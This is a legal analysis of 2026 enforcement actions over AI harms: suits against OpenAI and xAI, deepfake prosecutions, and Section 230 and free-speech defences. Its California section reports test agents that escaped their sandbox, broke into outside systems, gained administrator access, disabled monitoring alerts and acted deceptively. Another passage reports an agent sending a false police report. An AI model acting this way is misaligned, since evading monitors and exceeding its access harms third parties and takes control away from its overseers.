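Florida is asking for damages, including punitive damages, and for civil penalties under its consumer protection law. It also wants an injunction against collecting young children's data without notice and consent, and another against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

Florida's complaint asks the court to declare that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is itself a public nuisance. If a judge took that request literally, OpenAI could comply only by withdrawing the chatbot from the state. A court would be far more likely to order particular safeguards, but Florida would then have to say which ones, because the complaint does not list the changes OpenAI would have to make to ChatGPT's design.

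### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the strict liability claim the most consequential part of the complaint. Strict liability applies only to products. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property, but says other things can qualify if companies distribute them and people use them in much the same way as tangible property. ChatGPT is mass-marketed and works the same way for millions of people, which makes it look like a product. But its output is words, and courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product.

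In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat mushrooms that turned out to be poisonous, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that strict liability did not cover the book's contents. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be like the charts when it fails to do its job.

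The most relevant ruling came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead. The mother of the 14-year-old boy who died after talking to one of the company's chatbots had brought the suit. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It is the best authority Uthmeier has, although a Florida state judge does not have to follow it.

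Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what the chatbot says, and to a true statement about when a student union is crowded, where it favours OpenAI. Florida's main complaint, that ChatGPT is too agreeable, is harder to classify. OpenAI trains that tendency into the model, so it is like a design choice, but it appears only in the model's words. Excluding every defect that appears in words would leave courts little of a chatbot's design to examine, while counting all of them would make OpenAI strictly liable for wrong answers, which publishers are not.

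Judges in the social media cases have split on whether product liability law applies. In 2023 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed product liability claims against several platforms but allowed negligence claims, while a federal judge in the same state decided the product question separately for each feature. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case before Kuhl. A state that loses on product liability can therefore still win on negligence, but it has to show that the company was careless.

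California's courts may be the first to apply these rules to ChatGPT. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge signed an order coordinating a group of private suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The title has no legal effect. A later private suit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence as a hedge.

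The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. But its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts will also have to distinguish defects in a chatbot from bad information in its answers.

### The claims against Sam Altman

Florida sued Altman personally on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. A company's separate legal identity protects its shareholders and managers from its debts, but it does not protect managers from liability for their own wrongs. An executive who personally orders a dangerous act can be liable along with the company. Merely being in charge is not enough, whereas in the food and drug prosecutions an officer can be guilty because he had the authority to prevent the violation.

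Much of the complaint's material on Altman is therefore beside the point. It recounts disputes at Loopt, his first company, and at the start-up investor Y Combinator. It also quotes former colleagues who called him dishonest, often taking the quotes from an April 2026 New Yorker article. Courts generally do not allow evidence of a person's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion.

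The allegations about GPT-4o are much more useful. Florida says that OpenAI moved the model's launch to the day before a Google release in 2024 and replaced months of safety testing with one week. It also alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. Private plaintiffs have made similar claims. *A.Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses Altman of "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". If emails or witnesses confirm this, Florida could show that Altman took part in the decision and would not have to rely on his job title.

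Florida would still have to connect OpenAI's decision to test GPT-4o for only a week to an injury in the state. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o, including Raine, but the Florida State gunman is not among them. Because a short test harms nobody by itself, Florida also needs to show that a longer test would have found the fault and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

Altman may try to get himself dismissed from the case before a court rules on these issues. He lives in California, and Florida's Supreme Court held in 1993 that the Texas-based head of the company that owned 7-Eleven could not be sued in Florida over an attack on a store employee there. He had acted only for the company and outside the state. The court made an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so Florida may have to prove something about Altman's intentions after all to keep him in the case, but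 it left him out of the fraud count.

California was more cautious. It sued two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let it add people later if the evidence supports it.

### California's complaint and the move from intent to foreseeability

California's suit over the agents that attacked outside systems includes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Unlike Alabama, California identifies statements that may have misled people. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it constantly monitored its experimental models and kept them in secure test environments, while breaking its internal policies.

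The nuisance claim does not depend on those statements. It rests on what OpenAI could have expected to happen, and the complaint builds the argument in steps:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in networks and sometimes behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. It had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
2. It deliberately removed safeguards from the models during testing.
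3. It ran them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight.
4. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

The phrase "ignored or missed" would seriously weaken an indictment, because a prosecutor would have to prove which one the company did. Either is enough for a civil claim based on foreseeability, because a company that should have seen the danger is treated much like one that did.

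The federal hacking law requires someone to have intended the access that took place. In a civil negligence case, it is usually enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the victim or the method. OpenAI only had to be able to foresee that hacking agents with weak barriers around them might break into somebody's computers, not that they would attack Hugging Face.

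This makes it much easier to hold a company liable, but it also risks judging the company in hindsight. After a break-in, almost any earlier oddity in an agent's behaviour can look like a warning. A fair test would be based on what OpenAI's staff could have learned from the logs before July, and how much money and effort it would have taken to act on them.

#### The 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges more than 80 losses of control, but that count is hard to interpret without dates, definitions and the number of tests. Incidents before July would help prove that the attack was foreseeable, while later ones would show that the danger continues, which matters more for an injunction. Eighty serious escapes in a thousand tests would be more alarming than eighty minor ones in several million.

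Besides the break-ins at outside organisations, the complaint alleges that a group of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the problem extended beyond the test environment that failed in July.

#### The alleged obstruction and OpenAI's answer

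Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. But the complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, neither of which is aimed at companies that resist a subpoena. The accusation mainly explains why a court should step in. The alleged obstruction also gives Bonta a practical reason to sue, because the lawsuit lets him demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under a judge's supervision.

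OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the intrusion. He cited its technical report, the independent review, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. If those safeguards work, they weaken the case for an injunction, but they don't affect penalties for what has already happened.

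The company's objection that every major AI lab has the same problem is a poor defence to negligence. In a 1932 case, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In any case, four nonprofits have sued five developers at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and alleges among other things that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

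### Lead paint, opioids and the limits of public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a remedy for blocked roads and polluted rivers. Governments have since used it to sue makers of harmful products, with mixed results.

Governments' biggest court victory in a public nuisance suit was over lead paint. Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order that three of the companies pay to remove it, but only from houses built before 1951. The three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Rhode Island had lost a nearly identical case in 2008, when its Supreme Court ruled that poisoned children had suffered a private injury and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed them.

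In the opioid cases, drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay states and local governments more than $50 billion. Public nuisance was a leading claim, but the settlements show only what companies would pay to avoid a trial, and few appeals courts ruled on the theory. In November 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that the sale had not violated a right shared by the public, that the company did not control its pills after selling them, and that the money would pay for government programmes without stopping the cause of the harm. In the same month a California judge ruled for several opioid makers, even though the state had won a nuisance case over lead paint.

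#### Which public right?

A public right is one that everyone shares, such as the right to use a highway. Separate injuries to many people do not necessarily violate a public right. Florida's claim is vulnerable on this point because suicides, delusions and bad medical advice harm individuals through private conversations. The state's best answer is that its nuisance statutes mention injury to public health.

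California's claim involves something more obviously shared. Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from an AI company's experiments. The servers OpenAI's agents entered were mostly private property, so the company can argue that each owner suffered a separate trespass. But the appeals court in the lead paint case compared housing to water and electricity because the whole community needs it to be safe. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the systems that distribute software to much of the world.

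#### Control over the source

The Oklahoma court's objection about control is weak against an AI company, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT overnight, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not recall pills that patients already had. OpenAI had even more control over the test agents, at least legally, because no customer had them. Its inability to control the agents' behaviour does not help it, because it could have shut them down or declined to start them.

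Florida's claims over the shootings are harder to make because a gunman was the immediate cause of the harm. In 2001 a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gunmakers, calling it an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". OpenAI can argue that a chatbot company should not be liable for a shooting if gunmakers were not.

The lead paint decision could also hurt Bonta's case, because the court required proof that the companies actually knew how dangerous lead paint was inside homes when they promoted it. OpenAI will argue that Bonta must likewise prove actual knowledge, not just that the harm was foreseeable. He can answer that the paint companies sold a product that others then used, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself, and that California allows nuisance claims for a defendant's own negligent conduct. If that argument fails,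 he can still rely on his allegation that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous."

#### What it would mean to end the nuisance

A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it, a remedy called abatement. In lead paint cases, abatement meant paying contractors to remove the paint from houses. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, but those profits may be hard to identify because the experimental models were not on sale.

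A narrow order could require OpenAI to cut dangerous tests off from the internet, have people monitor them, and report every escape to the state. The company could continue its research under such an order, and a judge could tell whether it had complied. An order never to lose control of an agent would be too vague to enforce fairly. A ban on testing models without their safeguards could make the public less safe, because dangerous abilities might be discovered only after release.

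Some of the states' demands in the October suits go beyond better testing. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for that exists, so such an order could ban one company from developing these models indefinitely while its competitors continued developing theirs. A judge would have much the same reason to be cautious about imposing it as the Florida court had in the gunmakers' case.

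As of early December 2026, no ruling on the nuisance claim in either state's suit had become public. OpenAI's first challenge will probably be a motion to dismiss. In ruling on it, the judge would assume the state's factual allegations are true and decide only whether the law offers a remedy.

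## Sexual deepfake generators: reaching the toolmaker through laws on its users

California and Florida turned to public nuisance because no statute clearly covered what OpenAI had done. Many statutes do cover sexual deepfakes, which are fake but realistic nude or sexual images of real people. A student who makes one of a classmate and sends it around the school has probably broken several of them. But legislatures mostly had bullies and vengeful former partners in mind, so the laws punish whoever makes or shares an image and rarely mention the company whose software produced it.

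Pursuing users one at a time does little about the software, and victims are badly placed to pursue the company themselves. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to tell which website generated a particular image (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

### How California turns other laws into civil violations

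Under California's unfair competition law, a business practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law. The state's Supreme Court has said that the statute "borrows" violations of other laws and lets enforcers sue over them separately. A case works like this:

1. The enforcer identifies a law that the business has broken. It can be a criminal statute, a federal one, or one that only lets victims sue.
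2. The enforcer proves every element of that law, but only to the civil standard of proof.
3. The court can order the business to stop and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

Borrowing therefore changes who can bring the case and how much evidence they need. A city attorney cannot prosecute anyone for a federal crime, but can sue a business in state court for committing one. But the content of the borrowed law stays the same, so if it punishes only people who knowingly distribute an image, the city attorney has to prove that the company did so knowingly.

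### San Francisco's suit against the "nudify" websites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 websites that offered to "undress" photographs of women and girls. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to his office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Many of the owners had hidden their identities, and Chiu could not name them until March 2025, in the *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025). The complaint relies on 17 provisions of state and federal law.

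| Borrowed law | What it prohibits | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1708.86 | Creating and intentionally disclosing sexually explicit images of someone without consent | All ten |
| California Civil Code section 1708.85 and Penal Code section 647(j)(4) | Intentionally distributing images of someone's intimate body parts without consent | All ten |
| 15 U.S.C. section 6851 | Knowingly or recklessly disclosing intimate images across state lines | All ten |
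| Thirteen state and federal provisions on obscenity and child pornography | Knowingly making, distributing, selling or possessing such material | The six whose sites accepted photographs of children |

Chiu alleges that the websites either broke each law themselves, by making an image and delivering it to a customer, or aided and abetted customers who broke it. An owner might answer the first allegation by saying that the customer created the image and the site was only a tool. The second allegation could still apply in that case, but it requires a customer who committed a violation. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody may not have committed one, because the borrowed laws on images of adults mostly concern sharing. For those images, Chiu can still argue that making them is itself an unfair practice.

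Intent is much easier to prove here than against OpenAI. The court in *Lauria* said a jury could infer that a supplier intended its customers' crimes if the goods had no lawful use. The websites promised that customers could "see anybody nude", and one suggested getting a woman's nudes instead of "wasting time taking her out on dates". Several asked users to obtain consent, but according to the complaint they accepted any photograph without checking.

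The first result came in mid-2025, when Briver, a New Mexico company with two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a website again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). That amount would cover only 40 violations at $2,500 each, though the sites offered to undress anyone in seconds. Richard Tang, an owner in Illinois, settled later. Chiu told Mantzarlis that 11 of the original sites had shut down by February 2026, at least in California.

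#### Operators abroad

Seven of the ten named defendants are outside the United States, in Britain, Estonia, Spain and China. By February, Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not respond, against one British and two Estonian companies. He had still not managed to serve court papers on the owner in China. Winning a default judgment does not ensure that the city can collect a penalty in Estonia, and an owner can open a new site in the meantime. The complaint describes two owners in Spain who moved their "undress" feature to a new web address and assured customers that the prices and functions were the same.

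Chiu has had more success with the businesses that the websites depend on. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* reports that his office traced owners through companies that supplied search and payment services. Some domain registrars, which sell web addresses, also helped take sites down. The complaint goes further and asks the court to order registrars, web hosts, payment processors and sign-in services to cut the sites off once they have notice of an injunction. None of these businesses is a defendant, so they could object that the court is binding them without a trial. The image models that the sites use are open source, so shutting down a website does not remove them from circulation.

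In July 2026 Chiu moved on to app stores, writing to Apple and Google about 13 apps, mostly advertised for swapping faces, and giving the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply, according to TechSpot. He accused them of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps and taking a share of the payments. He no longer had to rely only on laws about users. A California law in force since January 2026 covers anyone who "knowingly facilitates" or "recklessly aids or abets" the making of such images, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Recklessness is much easier to prove than a wish for the user to succeed, and Chiu's letters put both companies on notice. Apple replied that it bans such apps and had removed three of them.

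### Grok and the American response

Unlike the nudify websites, which were small businesses with one purpose, Grok is a general-purpose chatbot. It is made by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and people use it on his social network X. In December 2025 Grok's image tools became available to all users, and people began asking it to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Over one 24-hour period, it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour, according to an analysis cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). That is roughly 160,000 images in a day, though many of them probably broke no law, since "suggestive" is a much broader category than the statutes use.

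California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter on 16 January. Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes* reports that he demanded the company stop creating sexually explicit images of children, or of adults who had not consented, and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" others in doing so. xAI had five days to respond. Bonta relied on public decency laws and the two-week-old deepfake law, according to CalMatters (2026). He acknowledged that the company had already taken some steps, such as blocking images of people in bikinis where such images are illegal.

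A cease and desist letter is only a warning, and no California suit over Grok had become public by early December. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

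Other enforcers did sue, but under consumer protection law. Baltimore sued first, in March, alleging that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people (GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*). Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November with the first state lawsuits against SpaceX, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia alleges that X falsely claimed in January to have stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, when users could still do this through a separate app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

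With a deception claim, Virginia does not have to connect the company to any particular user's crime. But the claim fits badly when the victim is a woman who has never used X and whose photograph someone else uploaded, because she never read the company's promises.

An enforcer who wanted to treat xAI as an accomplice could also use Virginia's evidence. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. xAI advertised a "spicy mode". After the outcry it limited image generation to paying users, which, Virginia argues, "simply made that generation profitable". The court in *Lauria* also treated a stake in customers' crimes as a sign of intent. But most of what people do with Grok is lawful, and subscribers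 pay the same whether or not they use it to generate nudes.

The company says it condemns such content and will pursue the people responsible (Focal News, *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes*, 2026). The suit fits xAI's position that the user is the wrongdoer. That same month, xAI sued a US state over a law against generating such images, citing free speech (Rochefort, *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder*, 2026).

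### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The act expressly includes "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

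The offence is publishing, so a company that only supplies the software does not commit it. Federal prosecutors could charge the company with aiding a user who published an image, but they would have to prove that it intended to help the user commit that crime. The case against xAI is somewhat stronger because Grok posted images publicly on X, and a prosecutor could argue that the company had published them itself. The prosecutor would still have to prove that xAI did so "knowingly", which is difficult, as with other autonomous output, because nobody at the company looked at each picture before it appeared. The act also covers only nudity and sexually explicit images, which leaves out most pictures of women in bikinis.

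Since 19 May 2026, the act's other main provision has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties even for a first violation.

X clearly has to comply as a host, but it can delete every reported image and still let Grok make new ones. The duty also began four months after the flood of images was at its worst. A nudify website may count as a platform too, because the act includes services whose regular business is making such images available. But by the time a victim learns of a picture, it is usually on a classmate's phone, and deleting it from the website would not remove that copy.

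### The criminal investigation in Paris

French prosecutors have gone much further than American ones. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in January 2025, after the lawmaker Éric Bothorel raised concerns that its algorithm was biased or manipulated. The unit later expanded the investigation to include posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, Bothorel and another lawmaker reported on 2 January 2026 that Grok had generated and published thousands of sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors added these to the investigation.

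The suspected offences now include complicity in possessing child sexual abuse material, denial of crimes against humanity, sharing of sexual deepfakes and fraudulent extraction of data. In February investigators searched X's French offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as managers of the platform "at the time of the events" (JusticeInfo's *France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows*). Neither attended. Yaccarino had resigned in July 2025, five months before Grok's image tools reached all users, so the deepfakes are a poor basis for a case against her.

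In the latest known step, on 7 May 2026, the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect. The judges decide whether to hold a trial at the end of the investigation, so being placed under formal investigation does not mean a suspect will be tried, let alone convicted.

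Musk denies the allegations and calls the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation", according to DW. The US Justice Department has reportedly refused to help the French investigators (Fortune, 2026), which will make it harder for them to obtain records and testimony in the United States. Paris prosecutors had also told American authorities they suspected that someone stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, but they have published no proof.

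### Why France could start with criminal law

French law makes a company liable for almost every offence in the criminal code if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed it on the company's behalf. American federal courts also convict companies, and for the acts of much more junior employees, so the French rule explains less of the difference between the two countries than it might seem to.

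The rules on accomplices make a bigger difference. American law generally requires an accomplice to want the crime to happen, while French law requires only that the accomplice help knowingly. France's highest criminal court applied this rule in 2021 to Lafarge, a cement maker that had paid armed groups in Syria, including the Islamic State, to keep its factory running. It held that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knows that others are committing them and its help makes them easier, even if it only wanted to continue doing business. The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, found Twitter not liable because it had merely failed to stop the Islamic State from using its service.

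The Paris case therefore centres on knowledge. Quartz (2026) reports allegations that Musk and X knew how people were using Grok. The company would struggle to deny knowing this after the first days of January, when lawmakers and newspapers in several countries were complaining about the images. Its lawyers can still argue that knowing about a general problem is different from knowing about a particular user's offence.

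France also has offences that cover this content. A 2024 law makes it a crime to share an AI-generated sexual image of a person without their consent. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or up to €300,000 for a company. Like the American laws, it targets sharing, so the images Grok posted publicly on X matter more than those it made in private. Holocaust denial is also a crime in France. The First Amendment protects it in the United States, so no prosecutor there could charge a company for a chatbot's denial, even if its managers clearly knew about it.

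## Free speech, Section 230 and federal preemption as defences

Free speech, Section 230 and preemption (the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law) are three defences that could defeat a case even if every fact the enforcer alleges is true. Judges often rule on them early, so a company that wins on one may never have to hand over its internal emails. The First Amendment protects even Holocaust denial, and it may also limit American cases over a chatbot's advice to an attacker.

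### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Facebook is not liable when a user posts a libel because the user wrote it. An AI company that wants the same protection must show that its chatbot's answer came from someone else.

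An AI company claiming Section 230 protection could attribute a chatbot's output to the people who wrote the training data, or to the user who asked the question. A Daily Journal article addresses the first argument, that a chatbot merely "remixes" what others have written. Its author, whose firm is suing Google over a chatbot's statements, replies that this argument fails when the chatbot itself made up the falsehood. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not protect companies whose chatbots create the content. Even Sam Altman has agreed that the law does not apply to generative AI, as a senator reminded him at a hearing quoted in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*.

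The Section 230 defence is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, much as a search engine does, than when it writes something new. If a chatbot tells a suicidal man he is ready, it is hard to name anyone else who provided that sentence. Between these extremes, courts usually ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. With a sexual deepfake, the user supplies the photograph and the idea, but the software adds the nudity, which is the unlawful part.

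In two rulings from March 2026, the outcome depended on whether Meta was accused of helping to create fraudulent advertisements or only of spreading them. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and made some of the images. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the wording but "that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that anything new a model generates falls outside the immunity.

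*Bouck* was an early ruling by one trial judge on unproven allegations, and no appeals court has decided the question for chatbots, partly because AI companies have seldom raised it. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not plead Section 230 when the mother of a 14-year-old sued it over his death. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes this to caution. As long as no court has ruled, a company can suggest that its chatbot's output is both protected speech and somebody else's content, but it could lose both arguments in a test case.

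The free speech and Section 230 defences also conflict. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's answers are its own expression, it more or less admits that nobody else provided them. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok, holding that its recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230.

### Why Section 230 stopped California but not the Justice Department

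Section 230 does not affect the enforcement of federal criminal law. But it bars liability under any state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section", including state criminal law. A state prosecutor can therefore lose a case that a federal prosecutor could bring on the same evidence. The federal exemption covers only criminal law, so the immunity also applies to the FTC's civil suits.

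In October 2016 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, charged Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising website Backpage, with pimping, including the pimping of minors. She charged the site's two main owners, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy. She argued that the men were living off prostitution because Backpage earned most of its money from sex advertisements.

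A Sacramento judge dismissed the case that December. Users had written the advertisements, and the executives were accused of publishing them for a fee. Prosecutors replied that Backpage had also used material from the advertisements to build pages on related websites, but the judge considered this the users' content in a new place. An AI company making the "remix" argument could cite that part of the ruling. However, Backpage had only rearranged existing text and pictures, while a language model composes its answers.

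Harris filed new charges before the end of the month. In August 2017 a second judge dismissed the pimping counts again but allowed money-laundering charges, which concerned the executives' own dealings with banks and card companies. Section 230 gave no immunity from federal charges. Federal prosecutors seized the website in April 2018, and Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy. That month Congress amended Section 230 to let states prosecute websites for conduct that also violates certain federal laws on sex trafficking and prostitution. The amendment made no such exception for murder, manslaughter or hacking.

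If a Florida court decided that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's information, Section 230 would block a state homicide charge against OpenAI regardless of what its executives knew or wanted. That outcome is unlikely because ChatGPT's answers, unlike Backpage's advertisements, were not written by customers. Lawyers for one victim's family in the Florida State shooting make a similar point, describing ChatGPT as a product that communicates directly with users "versus being a passive repository for information", according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

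Section 230 is also a weak defence for the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, because breaking into a server is not publishing. It does not cover a company's statements in its own advertisements either, which gives enforcers another reason to sue over false safety claims.

### Words that help someone commit a crime

In the free speech defence, the company argues that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words and that the state cannot punish anyone for them through a criminal charge or a civil suit. This defence does not depend on who provided the information.

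The Supreme Court protects even speech that favours violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of taking revenge on the government. A state may punish such speech only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to have that effect. Telling a user when a student union is busiest does not urge anyone to act, so an incitement theory would fail in the Florida investigation.

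Prosecutors would rely on the rule that speech loses its protection when it is part of a crime. A lookout who shouts that the police are coming has no free speech defence, and the Massachusetts high court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech argument on the same ground. But the rule generally requires criminal intent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration after interpreting it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or help with a particular violation.

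The closest precedent for cases about a chatbot's instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting murder, and a trial judge dismissed the case because the book did not incite imminent violence.

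The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, reversed that decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime, but not detailed instructions supplied to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before trial, and stopped selling the book.

*Rice* is of limited help to enforcers because Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended to help murderers and knew they would use the book. It made this unusual concession to get a quick ruling on the First Amendment. The Fourth Circuit warned that free speech might well protect a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that someone would misuse its information. Nobody suggests that OpenAI built ChatGPT to help murderers, and most people who ask when a building is busiest have an innocent reason, such as avoiding a queue.

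The free speech defence threatens civil cases more than criminal ones. Prosecutors who charge OpenAI as an accomplice already have to prove intent, so the First Amendment adds little to what they must prove. Negligence and product liability claims are attractive because they don't require intent, but a judge who followed the warning in *Rice* might require it when the claim is about words. Courts have generally rejected similar suits over films and video games. In 2002, for instance, a federal appeals court dismissed claims that violent games had led a 14-year-old to shoot his classmates in Kentucky.

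Enforcers can reply that a game's publisher cannot tell which player is dangerous, whereas ChatGPT answers one person at a time and can use what that person has just written, such as messages about suicide and guns. This argument gets stronger as the user's messages become more explicit, and it would be strongest if the company had already reviewed the account.

### Garcia and the question of whose speech it is

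A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a free speech defence has to rest on somebody else's. OpenAI could argue that it speaks through ChatGPT because its staff chose the training data and shaped the model's behaviour. But nobody at OpenAI chose the particular sentence that caused the harm, so it is hard to say what the company was trying to express.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old's death, Character.AI relied instead on its users' free-speech right to receive information. Judge Anne Conway accepted in May 2025 that the company could assert that right for its users, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center at MTSU reported. She thought Character.AI had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

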